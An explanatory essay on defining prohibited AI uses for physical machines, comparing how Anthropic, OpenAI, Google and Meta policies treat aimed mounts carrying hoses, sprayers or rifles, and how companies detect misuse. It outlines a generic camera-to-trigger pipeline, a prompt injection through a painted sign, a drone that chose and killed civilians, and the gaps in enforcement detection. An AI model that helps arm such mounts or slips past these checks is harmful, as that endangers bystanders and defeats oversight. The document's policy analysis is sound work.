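# Defining prohibited AI uses by actuator type, by intent, or by consequence

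## What are the three ways to define a prohibited use?

Governments prohibit some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) software, and of machines that run it, through statutes, treaties and export controls. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do so through usage policies, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model. Prohibitions are harder to draft when the software moves something physical, because the same camera, computer and motors can serve harmless or deadly ends. There are broadly three ways to define a prohibited use: by the hardware, by the purpose of the people who make, sell or use that hardware, or by the harm that follows.

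A motorised mount that swivels and tilts can carry a camera and a small computer running aiming software. The same mount can put out fires with a fire-hose nozzle, kill weeds with a herbicide sprayer, or kill people with a rifle. Working systems similar to each version already exist. Quenzel, Sekin and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial Assistance System for Automated Firefighting during Turntable Ladder Operations*, automated a fire monitor, the swivelling water gun at the top of a fire engine's ladder, and tested it in Dortmund. Rasool, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying*, built a weed-spraying robot in South Dakota. The closest system to the rifle version is the US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, which Mobility Engineering Tech's *Killer Robots* describes as a stabilised mount with sensors and fire-control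 software.

### From camera to trigger

A control pipeline is the chain from sensor to detection, decision, aiming and command that drives an actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the world (a motor, valve, nozzle, laser or trigger mechanism). For the three machines it runs roughly like this:

1. A camera takes a picture. The Dortmund system has thermal and colour cameras on a drone, because trees or walls may hide the fire from the ladder. The South Dakota robot has colour cameras on its spray boom.
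2. Software detects possible targets in the picture. In Dortmund it keeps the hottest regions and draws boxes round them. Rasool and colleagues trained and tested neural networks on 443 labelled photographs of potted hibiscus, which stood in for weeds. A rifle mount would need a network trained on people or vehicles, or an operator watching a screen.
3. The software tracks the target from one picture to the next. This code carries over easily from machine to machine. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, a computer security researcher who also builds autonomous drones, considers the tracking software on a small attack drone effectively the same as the software a ground-based gun needs to follow that drone.
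4. Someone or something picks a target. In Dortmund a firefighter does it, on a handheld game console. On the sprayer nobody does: every weed the network detects gets a dose.
5. The computer works out the aiming angles from the positions of mount and target. Quenzel and colleagues use a ballistic model of the water jet, and a rifle needs the same kind of calculation with a bullet's speed and drag. The South Dakota nozzles do not swivel, so there the software only selects which one to open. The laser weeder in *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025) is closer to the imaginary mount, since its controller turns a weed's coordinates into a number of steps for each motor.
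6. A command goes to the actuator. For the sprayer this is a short line of text, "ON" plus a nozzle number and a dose, and a valve opens less than 250 milliseconds after detection. A similar signal could pull a trigger. The Dortmund software can aim but cannot fire, so to speak: the nozzle has no valve, and the crew on the ground controls the water.
7. The machine corrects its aim. Sensors on the motors report the actual angle, and a control loop closes the gap. Checking where the water lands is harder. *Skyeye Team at MBZIRC 2020* (2021), an account of a firefighting competition robot, describes a nozzle that sweeps in a cross for 60 seconds because the robot's own sensors can hardly make out the jet.

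The machines first differ at detection, mostly in their data, such as which photographs trained the network or where someone set a threshold. The Dortmund team had to adjust its thermal camera because a person could otherwise look about as bright as a fire, so a fire detector with the wrong setting is already partway to detecting people. After detection, the machines can share nearly everything except the constants in the ballistic model, until the command reaches a valve or a trigger.

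Precision does not separate weapons from civilian machines, because some civilian tasks, such as weeding, need it too. At the fastest speed the Dortmund team tested, the monitor's average error was 0.45 degrees vertically and about one degree horizontally, and the team put the worst-case miss at 1.2 metres. That is accurate enough for a water jet but poor for a rifle. The motors on the weeding robot *BonnBot-I* (2023), however, can move a spray nozzle in steps as small as a tenth of a millimetre.

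The computer doesn't reveal much about the use either. Rasool and colleagues ran their weed sprayer on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for running neural networks on a machine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone carrying a Jetson Orin module selected its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found the object-recognition code in the wreckage, unencrypted and still readable. So only someone with the wreckage could inspect the code that distinguished this computer from a weed sprayer's.

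### A shared autopilot

The best-documented case of shared control software is ArduPilot, a free, open-source autopilot that keeps a drone level and flies it between waypoints. Spraying is one of its built-in functions. *Crop Sprayer*, a page of ArduPilot's manual, explains how to connect a pump to one of the autopilot's outputs and assign that output function number 22. The software then varies the flow with the drone's speed. By default, the pump runs at 10 per cent power at one metre per second and at full power at ten metres per second.

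On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a control system built around ArduPilot, with a hobbyist's computer, a webcam and a mobile modem. Weaver also concluded from the released footage that the drones used ArduPilot. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, recognised it too and wrote "launched from my basement 18 years ago" under a video of the attack. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but independent assessments had identified only about a dozen when Weaver wrote, five days after the attack.

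ArduPilot held the drones steady and could take them to a waypoint, after which human operators appear to have steered them onto the aircraft by hand. CSIS thinks that image recognition, trained on old bombers in a Ukrainian museum, probably helped in the final dive, but it found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. The sprayer and the attack drone therefore shared flight control, but nobody has shown that they shared detection or aiming. The same is true of the US Army's resupply convoys and an unmanned missile launcher that uses their driving software, described in *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires* (Aliotta, 2021). Even so, a ban on ArduPilot itself would ground the crop sprayers, and it could hardly stop a state at war from using a copy it already has.

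### Hardware, intent and consequence

A hardware test is a rule that applies because of what a machine is or can physically do. An intent test applies because of the maker's, seller's or user's purpose, whether stated or inferred. A consequence test applies because of harm that has occurred or is likely to occur. In practice, much of the difference between them is in who knows the relevant fact and when they know it.

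| Test | Fact it depends on | Who holds that fact | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Parts, power, range, precision, attachments | The manufacturer, and a regulator who inspects a sample | Before sale, though a buyer may refit the machine later |
| Intent | What someone means to do with the machine | The user above all; sellers and AI companies infer it from orders and messages | Partly at sale, more during use; it can change at any time |
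| Consequence | Injury or damage, actual or probable | Users and victims, then investigators; for probable harm, whoever has tested the machine | Probable harm before sale, as an estimate; actual harm only afterwards |

How much the hardware row prohibits depends on how the word "can" is read, although it looks the firmest of the three. *BonnBot-I* describes a robot with spray nozzles on a frame designed to take other tools, such as mechanical hoes. In September 2025 DRONELIFE reported on a heavy-lift drone set up for both crop spraying and wildfire suppression, which combines two of the three machines in one airframe. If a rule covers anything an owner could attach, a bare mount counts as a rifle mount from the day it leaves the factory. If it covers only what the maker fitted, an owner with a drill could get around it in an afternoon. Regulators' categories face the same problem. *The Militarization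 of Technology*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that some technologies once classed as civilian may need reclassifying as dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

ArduPilot's developers apply an intent test to themselves. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge to try to understand the intent behind their work where a vehicle might become a weapon, and not to "knowingly" support weaponisation. The project has since extended the idea to AI coding assistants. Under its contribution guidelines, they must never generate code that supports weaponisation. It is hard to see how an assistant could comply except in blatant cases. A patch that steadies a drone in gusty wind helps a sprayer and a bomber equally, and the assistant cannot tell which it is for unless the person asking reveals it. The test also has almost no effect on what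 users do with the software. When a user complained about military drones running on ArduPilot's products, in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member answered that the developers could do little beyond declining to support or advertise such uses.

A consequence test avoids guessing at motives, but in its pure form it has to wait for the harm, which is tolerable in some cases and not in others. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set beforehand, and lists four things that bear on the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay for the harm, whether that party will face a suit at all, and what the system costs to run. Lawsuits work fairly well for herbicide that drifts onto a neighbour's field, because the farmer knows the wind and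 the nozzle better than any regulator does and can usually pay. They work badly for the rifle, because no payment makes up for a death and the person who set up the mount may be far away and unknown.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

A rule is overinclusive when it catches harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. Many rules do both. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving, but it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and allows many adults who don't.

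Suppose the aim is to stop machines from attacking people. A hardware rule against camera-aimed motorised mounts would ban those that carry rifles, but also those that carry fire hoses or weed sprayers. Limiting the rule to mounts that carry firearms would exempt the hoses and sprayers, but also a weeding laser that someone points at a pedestrian's eyes. An intent rule against mounts "meant to injure" would cover the laser if its owner revealed the plan, but it would also cover someone who boasts about a machine too inaccurate to hit anyone. A consequence rule against mounts that have injured someone would allow the rifle until it injured a person, and would ban a fire monitor whose jet knocked down and injured a bystander during a rescue.

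These mistakes differ in how serious they are and in how easily an official can correct them. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems to take less authority than using the sign to keep out bears and pigs, because the sign doesn't mention them. Schauer adds that this depends on how much one fears officials who overreach. By that reasoning, a regulator could exempt a fire brigade from a broad ban on aimed mounts more readily than it could stretch a firearms ban to cover lasers, which is some reason to draft broadly and list exemptions.

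Applying even a hardware rule may require considering its purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. Hart held that such a rule clearly covers some cases, such as ordinary cars, but has doubtful cases at its edges. Fuller responded with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. A rifle mount in a museum raises the same problem for a ban on armed robots. Both examples concern the rule's purpose, which a judge can try to reconstruct from the text and its context, whereas an intent test depends on the user's purpose.

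Most rules combine several tests, and many also depend on who the user is. Some export controls, for example, include both a limit on the size of a drone's spray tank and rules about the buyer's plans. The *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, a drone-parts maker, rules out sales when the "intended use" is integration into weapons, names types of equipment such as guns and missile guidance, and bars buyers in Russia, Iran and several other places regardless of intent.

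Another common addition is whether a human makes the decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from a campaign for limits on such weapons, separates systems that apply force when their sensors detect a target from those where a person sets the specific place and moment. That distinction matters a great deal for weapons, but it does not rank the three machines by danger. The South Dakota sprayer and the *Skyeye* firefighting robot both find and spray their targets without a human decision, while a soldier can decide every shot from a remotely operated rifle. A rule based only on who decides would therefore prohibit the weed sprayer and allow the rifle.

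## What do AI companies' usage policies say about physical systems?

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in late 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs its Claude models, took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Both companies ban weapons work in their general terms, and both allow riskier kinds of automation only if a person stays involved in some way. Anthropic's policy covers machines in much more detail. Its bans depend on purpose and function, and a list of hardware capabilities determines which permitted machines need extra safeguards.

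That split is sensible because a hardware test covers many harmless machines. Banning a harmless robot arm would end someone's project, whereas a safeguard rule would require the owner to add a stop button, which the arm probably needed anyway.

### Anthropic's weapons ban

Three clauses in the weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are relevant to motorised mounts. Users may not develop, modify, design or test weapons or other systems, "including retrofitted hardware, designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". They may not develop or operate software or components for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". They also may not put weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform.

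The words "designed to" create a test of the designer's intent, which can be inferred from the design. For example, a customer who asks Claude for a bracket that absorbs recoil and a solenoid strong enough to pull a trigger has revealed the purpose without stating it. The mention of retrofitted hardware extends the test to modified equipment, because an owner who bolts a rifle to a farm mount has designed a new system, even if the mount was made for farm work.

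The software clause applies to a function in the control pipeline, so it covers a programmer who never handles a gun. But the same tracking code can be used in weapons and other devices, and it counts as "targeting" only when it serves a weapon. Unless the user mentions a rifle, or the code contains something like a bullet's drag coefficient, Claude has little evidence of whether the code is for a weapon, so hard cases still depend on the user's intent.

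Anthropic's policy is ambiguous in places. The forbidden items include "dangerous materials", and it is unclear whether "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" limits that item or only the "other systems" at the end of the list. If it limits only the other systems, Anthropic forbids chemists to use its models to improve a herbicide. That is almost certainly not the aim, since another part of the policy lets machines dispense hazardous chemicals under safeguards, but a herbicide company would want explicit confirmation. The policy also does not specify what the force must be lethal to, though presumably a sprayer does not count as a weapon because its herbicide kills weeds.

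### Six capabilities that trigger safeguards

Anthropic's rules for "High-risk Physical Actions" can cover machines that are not weapons. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and the hardware, or equipment linked to it, has any of six capabilities.

| Capability | Words that narrow it | Which mounts it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Move through shared space, as a vehicle, drone or mobile robot | People may be present, or the machine is on a road, on a waterway or in airspace | Any mount on wheels or on a drone |
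| Apply force, as an arm, press, hoist, door or conveyor | Able to strike, crush, pin or drop a load on someone nearby | A heavy mount that swings fast |
| Control hazardous energy or materials, such as flame, pressure, high voltage, lasers or chemicals | At levels capable of causing injury | Fire hose, herbicide sprayer, laser weeder |
| Act on the human body, by giving a drug or moving an instrument in tissue | None | None of them |
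| Control safety systems, such as fire suppression, alarms, emergency shut-offs or locks | For locks and barriers, only those that could confine a person | Fire hose |
| Run industrial processes | A fault could injure workers or the public, even indirectly through a defective product | A mount on a production line |

Few of these categories depend on hardware alone. A wheeled sprayer counts as moving through shared space only if people may be present, so the same machine could fall outside that category in a sealed greenhouse and inside it beside a footpath. The hazardous materials category depends on what is in the tank. A sprayer full of water falls outside it, unless the pressure alone could hurt someone, but the owner can change that within minutes by adding concentrate.

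The phrase "linked equipment" partly settles how to read "can". It suggests counting whatever is attached to the mount, but not what an owner might attach later. A bare mount would then need safeguards only if it were heavy or fast enough to hurt someone by itself.

### A person who can stop the machine

For all six capabilities, Anthropic requires a qualified individual who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any limits, such as those on speed, force, reach, pressure, dose and operating area.

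Anthropic tells users they should assess certain risks before they connect a model to hardware. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads or sees. For a machine with a camera, a painted sign might be enough. Suppose Claude directs a fire monitor and commands it to turn 40 degrees to the left. A separate controller running a few lines of fixed code compares that angle with the sector the crew has set and blocks any turn outside it. A steel end stop does the same job without code. Neither reads language, so prompt injection doesn't work on either.

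The independent limits probably do more for safety than the stop button. The South Dakota weed sprayer opens a valve in about the time a person needs to react to a flash of light, and judging a picture takes longer. A supervisor could therefore prevent later mistakes but not the first. The policy also requires only that the supervisor be *able* to observe and stop the equipment. It sets no maximum distance or number of machines per person, so a farmer watching ten sprayers on one phone screen might comply.

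The clause on limits covers "any operating limits" but does not clearly require the user to set them. Anthropic presumably expects limits to exist, since the clause's heading refers to independent safety limits as one of the required controls. But the clause gives no figures, so an owner could set a limit that restricts nothing, such as a permitted sector of 360 degrees.

The user must also work out what a safe state is. A closed valve is safe for a sprayer, but if a fire monitor is shielding a crew from heat, closing its valve when the internet connection drops could be the most dangerous option. A sensible design would hold the last aim and leave control of the water to the crew, which the wording seems to allow.

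### What the safeguards leave out

Anthropic exempts consumer and household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits, provided that the worst possible outcome is "discomfort or inconvenience". This is a consequence test. Anthropic probably means the worst realistic outcome, because the exemption would cover almost nothing if "possible" had its ordinary meaning. Someone could trip over a robot vacuum cleaner and break a hip, for example, and a thermostat could leave a baby in a freezing room.

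A more important exemption covers plans, code, toolpaths, waypoints and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them. Suppose an engineer has Claude write the aiming software for a weed sprayer, then reads, tests and installs it. The sprayer may then open its valves thousands of times a day without anyone's approval, but Claude is no longer choosing anything. The engineer is responsible for the code, much as if a junior colleague had written it. Fast aiming loops will usually fall under this exemption, because a large model on a distant server is poorly suited to a job that takes a quarter of a second.

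"Review" can mean very different amounts of work. Checking one command ("spray row 14") takes a moment, but checking 5,000 lines of control code takes days, and many engineers would run the tests and skim the rest. The policy requires a qualified person to review high-risk advice, such as a diagnosis, "meaningfully", but the exemption for machines doesn't include that word.

Two smaller exemptions cover equipment that only monitors and reports, and laboratory instruments that handle harmless materials inside an enclosure. None of the exemptions affects the weapons ban, so an engineer who uses Claude to write code for aiming a rifle breaks the policy even if they review the code carefully.

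### OpenAI's shorter rules

OpenAI's policy covers weapons in one line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" for conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. It has no "designed to" clause and doesn't define a weapon, so users have less wording to dispute but also less guidance. In ordinary speech, many objects count as weapons only when someone intends to use them that way, so the word "weapon" already involves intent.

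If the policy covers other machines at all, it does so through its ban on automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. This is a consequence test, accompanied by a list of sectors that includes critical infrastructure and product safety components, as well as housing, credit, education and others that have little to do with machinery. The list omits farming and robotics, but it opens with "such as", so the ban may still cover them.

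OpenAI does not define "product safety components". The EU's AI Act uses a similar term for a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. An example is the light curtain in front of an industrial press, which halts the press when a hand breaks the beam. If human review must come before each action, no such part could comply, because a light curtain that needed a supervisor's approval would stop the press too late. The text could mean either that OpenAI intends to keep its models out of fast safety equipment altogether, which would be defensible, or that "review" includes checking the system before anyone switches it on.

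Anthropic's safety-systems category, which covers the triggering of emergency shut-offs, requires a person who can interrupt the machine, not one who approves each step. Approval in advance can prevent the first bad action, and it suits slow decisions such as whether to shut down a water main. The power to interrupt suits machines that act many times a minute, though it lets some mistakes through. Neither is better in every case, but OpenAI's policy uses one phrase to cover both loan applications and valves.

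Both companies can vary their rules by agreement. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the use and the safeguards. National security and law enforcement work also requires OpenAI's approval.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's weapons clause originally depended on harm to people. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade customers to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The *Usage Policy* (2024) kept the phrase about human life but changed the verbs to produce, modify, design, market or distribute. Without "utilize", the clause on a literal reading covered building a rifle mount but not operating an existing one. Other clauses, such as those on violence and battlefield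 management, would have prohibited most such uses.

The September 2025 version gave weapons their own section and extended the ban to work on weaponisation and delivery, but kept the phrase about harm to human life. In 2026 Anthropic replaced that phrase with "lethal or destructive force" and covered operation again through the clause on software. This widens the ban to machines built to destroy property, such as a drone that burns out radar antennas. It may also narrow the ban slightly, because a device that injures without killing more clearly causes harm to human life than delivers lethal force. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, highlights the explicit coverage of software, components and the arming of drones.

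In 2023 Anthropic's rules on human review required a professional to check legal, medical and financial advice that businesses gave to consumers. By June 2024 the rules covered seven categories, including insurance, employment, housing and journalism, but still not hardware. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. That version would probably not have covered a factory robot, even if robots had been a listed category.

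The 2026 version applies to anyone who controls the listed equipment, including factories. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic reorganized the seven categories into eleven areas for advice and decisions and added the six physical ones. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic presents most of the revision as clarification, prompted partly by misuse in weapons development and surveillance over the previous year, but describes the controls on autonomous physical action as an addition. Even the clarifications may matter in practice because, as Cornelißen points out, a client or a company's own lawyers can cite explicit wording against a product team.

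Anthropic also lowered the evidence it needs to suspend a customer. Rijo notes that the 2025 text allowed suspension if the company learned of a violation, while the 2026 text requires only that it suspect one. The change is probably unavoidable for physical systems, because a company that sees only messages and code will rarely learn what someone has bolted to a mount.

OpenAI, by contrast, began by vetting applications before launch. Its policy's changelog lists detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and separate requirements for each category of application in June 2022. In October 2022 the company "moved to an outcomes-based approach" and let developers launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations.

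The changelog doesn't define "outcomes-based", and the label is a little misleading. OpenAI moved its checks from the proposed application to the observed use, but it continued to ban named activities whether or not anyone was hurt. Its 2023 policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave examples, including weapons development, "military and warfare", and the operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water.

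On 10 January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" and kept its ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. In its changelog entry for that day, OpenAI described the new policies only as "clearer" and "more service-specific". The deleted ban applied to a whole sector, so it would have barred an army fire brigade from using OpenAI's models to aim a hose at a burning hangar, a use that the weapons ban doesn't prohibit.

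The rule on critical infrastructure also changed from a flat ban to a condition. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, banned automating "high-stakes decisions" in critical infrastructure and other areas without human review. The 2026 text replaces "decisions" with "actions" and adds the explanation about effects on safety. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this a clarification, but it improves the rule for machines, because opening a valve is certainly an action, while it is debatable whether a control loop "decides" to open it.

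### Google, Meta and a robot model built on Llama

Google's general rules do not appear to have been written with machines in mind. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bars automated decisions made without human supervision that harm individual rights in high-risk domains. Its examples of these domains, which include employment, health care, finance and housing, resemble Anthropic's old list and do not include machinery. For Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model released in 2025 that helps robots interpret a scene and plan a task, Google's developer documentation makes the developer responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. Unlike Anthropic's rule, it does not specify a stop control or an independent limit.

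Meta's terms for Llama, its family of downloadable models, come closest to a hardware ban. They prohibit activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and list "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" as an example. Meta introduced the phrase with Llama 2 in 2023 and kept it for Llama 4 in 2025. A separate item covers guns and weapon development.

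It is unclear whether the machinery clause forbids every use of Llama to operate heavy machinery, on the view that all such use is risky, or only the uses that put someone in danger. On the broad reading, a weed sprayer on a large tractor would break the terms even in an empty field, while the same sprayer on a small garden robot would not, even among children. The clause makes no allowance for a supervisor or an independent speed limit, so adding them does not help an operator comply.

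The same problem affects developers who build on Llama. Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions released OpenVLA, a robot-control model, in 2024. It turns a camera picture and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The team built it on Llama 2 and warns users that the trained model is subject to Llama's licence. A laboratory can therefore use OpenVLA to pick up a cup, but adapting it to drive an excavator would fall under a clause that Meta wrote for a language model.

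### Sorting the three machines

Anthropic and OpenAI both clearly ban the rifle mount. Anthropic bans it as a system designed to deliver lethal force, and also bans its aiming software and its installation on an unmanned platform. OpenAI bans developing or using it. Neither policy makes a general exception for hunting or target shooting, so the bans would also apply to a gun club that wanted a remotely aimed rifle for testing ammunition.

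Both companies allow the herbicide sprayer. If Claude chose which weeds to spray without a person approving each dose, Anthropic's safeguards would apply if the chemical was strong enough to injure someone. OpenAI's policy would require some form of human review depending on whether spraying materially affects a person's safety and whether a field counts as a sensitive area. It probably wouldn't require review for a remote field, but it might well for a strip of grass beside a school.

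The fire hose is also permitted. The Dortmund arrangement, in which a firefighter picks the target and the crew controls the water, fits both policies fairly well. The software corrects the aim by itself between those two human decisions, and a strict reader could call each correction an output that nobody approved. But the crew can see the jet and shut it off, so the arrangement still meets Anthropic's main requirement. Anthropic would accept a robot like the *Skyeye* team's, which finds and sprays the fire without a human decision, if it had a supervisor and independent limits. OpenAI's rule could forbid that robot at a real fire, because firefighting is plausibly an essential government service and no one reviews the robot's choice.

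The same nozzle, aimed at a crowd, works as a police water cannon. Anthropic's weapons clause might not cover this use, because a water cannon is not clearly designed to deliver lethal or destructive force, though many people would call it a weapon. The policy's separate ban on facilitating violence or intimidation against individuals or groups fits better, because it depends on the act rather than the equipment and so can apply even when the equipment is a fire engine.

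A weapons rule could also cover an ordinary tool, such as a laser weeder, which burns plants with a beam that could blind a passer-by. The weeder was plainly not a weapon under Anthropic's 2024 wording, because nobody designs a weeder to harm human life. An overly literal reading of the 2026 wording could include it, because the beam delivers destructive force to plants. It is better read as an ordinary tool that needs safeguards, since the policy lists lasers above eye-safe and skin-safe levels among the hazards that users may control under supervision. A mechanical shroud that keeps the beam pointed at the soil would be a good independent limit. OpenAI's unqualified term "weapons" causes less trouble here because hardly anyone would apply it to a weeder.

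A literal reading of the policies causes the most trouble for bird-scarers. Farmers use lasers, gas cannons and drones to frighten birds away from crops, and a water jet on the motorised mount would do the same. Since 2024 Anthropic has prohibited facilitating "any act of violence or intimidation targeting individuals, groups, animals, or property", and a bird-scarer's whole function is to intimidate animals. The clause is in a section on violent extremism and hateful behaviour, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have had birds in mind, but the policy has no exception for pest control. OpenAI lists intimidation under the heading "Protect people", so its prohibition doesn't cover birds.

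Anthropic's usage policy may also restrict a useful safety feature. A fire monitor or laser weeder should detect bystanders and avoid aiming at them, which requires following their movements. The policy forbids users to "target or track" a person without consent by monitoring their location or movements, including in real time. A detector that stores no images and identifies no one probably qualifies for the policy's exemption for anonymised analysis. If it doesn't, the rule against surveillance would discourage builders from including a detector that protects bystanders.

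## How do AI companies detect and stop prohibited physical uses?

A company enforcing a usage policy rarely sees the machine its model controls. If a control program asks the model to turn a mount 20 degrees and pulse output 3 for 200 milliseconds, the request looks the same whether that output drives a valve or a trigger.

How much more the company sees depends on how the builder uses the model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robots, including a real four-legged Unitree Go2, through methods ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. The company can tell the purpose of an instruction such as "put out the fire in the shed", but usually not that of a motor command. If a builder uses a model only to write the aiming code and then runs that code on their own computer, the company receives nothing while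 the machine is operating.

The useful evidence is mostly in the material surrounding a request, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, a camera image showing a gun barrel, or an earlier conversation about recoil. Account history helps when someone asks for a bracket in March and a trigger mechanism in May, though they could split the work between two companies. Sometimes the best evidence comes from outside the service.

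### The ChatGPT rifle

In January 2025, a video of a voice-controlled rifle spread on social media. Its builder, an engineer known online as STS 3D, stood beside a motorised assembly about the size of a washing machine (Tangermann, *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull*). When the engineer said, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," the rifle swung to each side and fired what appeared to be blanks. A cheerful synthetic voice from OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building spoken applications, then offered further assistance.

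The machine seems to have started as a desk chair. The engineer's YouTube channel, STS 3D, which recently posted *Here's a quick update on Sentradel, the new company I’m starting*, has an older video called "New desk chair design", tagged "robotics". Parts 2 and 3 of a "project build" follow it. Later videos show control software, a simulation of aiming and firing with a laser, a recoil management system and a tracking system. The "LLM based control interface", which uses a large language model, came after all of these. A motorised chair is harmless, and a laser pointer on a motorised mount could be a toy, but a recoil management system is almost certainly for a gun. The machine's purpose was therefore clear by that video at the latest, before the engineer had shown a language model controlling it.

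Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reported that a video of the turret went viral on Reddit and that OpenAI had viewed it. In a statement to the news site Futurism, quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, OpenAI said it had "proactively identified this violation" and told the developer to stop before Futurism asked about it. It cited its bans on developing or using weapons and on automating "certain systems that can affect personal safety". OpenAI also revoked the engineer's API access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*.

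"Proactively" here means before a journalist asked, which may still have been well after the video was posted. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say whether a classifier, an employee or a member of the public noticed the rifle first. If OpenAI learned of it through the video, detection depended largely on the engineer posting it, and someone who built the same machine and posted nothing might have kept their access for much longer.

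OpenAI could have detected this use from the messages alone, but not reliably. A classifier could flag "we're under attack", but someone making a video game might say that too. LatestLY's *Engineer develops ChatGPT powered sentry rifle that can take voice commands* describes another clip, in which the engineer says "begin color tracking on the color black" and the gun shoots black balloons. The same command would suit a fruit-sorting machine. OpenAI could have recognised it as a firing command only from other information, perhaps the instructions the engineer had written for the model.

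It is also unclear how much the ban limited the machine. Tangermann could not tell how the engineer had integrated OpenAI's service. If ChatGPT only turned speech into commands, which the order of the videos suggests, the rifle lost voice control but could still track and aim. The engineer went on to work in the same field at a new company, Sentradel, which builds turrets that shoot down small drones. Deep Tech Week's *Sentradel* describes modes with and without a human in the loop. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that a co-founder had previously developed automated turrets at a firm called STS Innovations. By withdrawing its service, OpenAI did about all a company can do to control someone else's hardware.

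### From a flag to a ban

The *Executive Summary* (2026) on Anthropic's transparency site gives a fairly detailed account of the company's enforcement. The first step is usually a classifier, an automated system that sorts messages and flags likely violations. Some classifiers work in real time and can block an answer. The newest ones also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic can also steer the model away from a harmful response. Under its usage policy, triggering a block does not by itself mean that a customer has broken the rules.

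Human investigators compare activity across accounts and check it against outside information about threats to find patterns that can't be seen in any single message. Anthropic also pays a vendor to search public sources and send alerts about abuse of its platform, which is probably how it would learn about a viral turret video.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn a customer, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that API customers, who build their own products on Claude, are warned based on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. This makes sense for a business with thousands of users, a few of whom will inevitably misbehave, but it is less suited to detecting a weapon, since a rifle mount may need only a handful of commands. Depending on how Anthropic sets the threshold, twenty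 firing commands could go unnoticed in an account otherwise used to schedule irrigation.

The total number of accounts Anthropic bans has grown very quickly. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. The low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean the other bans were right, because many of the accounts may have been disposable ones that nobody bothered to defend.

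These figures cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic counts its child-safety reports separately (15,079 in the first half of 2026) but gives no such count for weapons or machinery, so an outsider can't tell how many users, if any, it has banned for prohibited physical uses.

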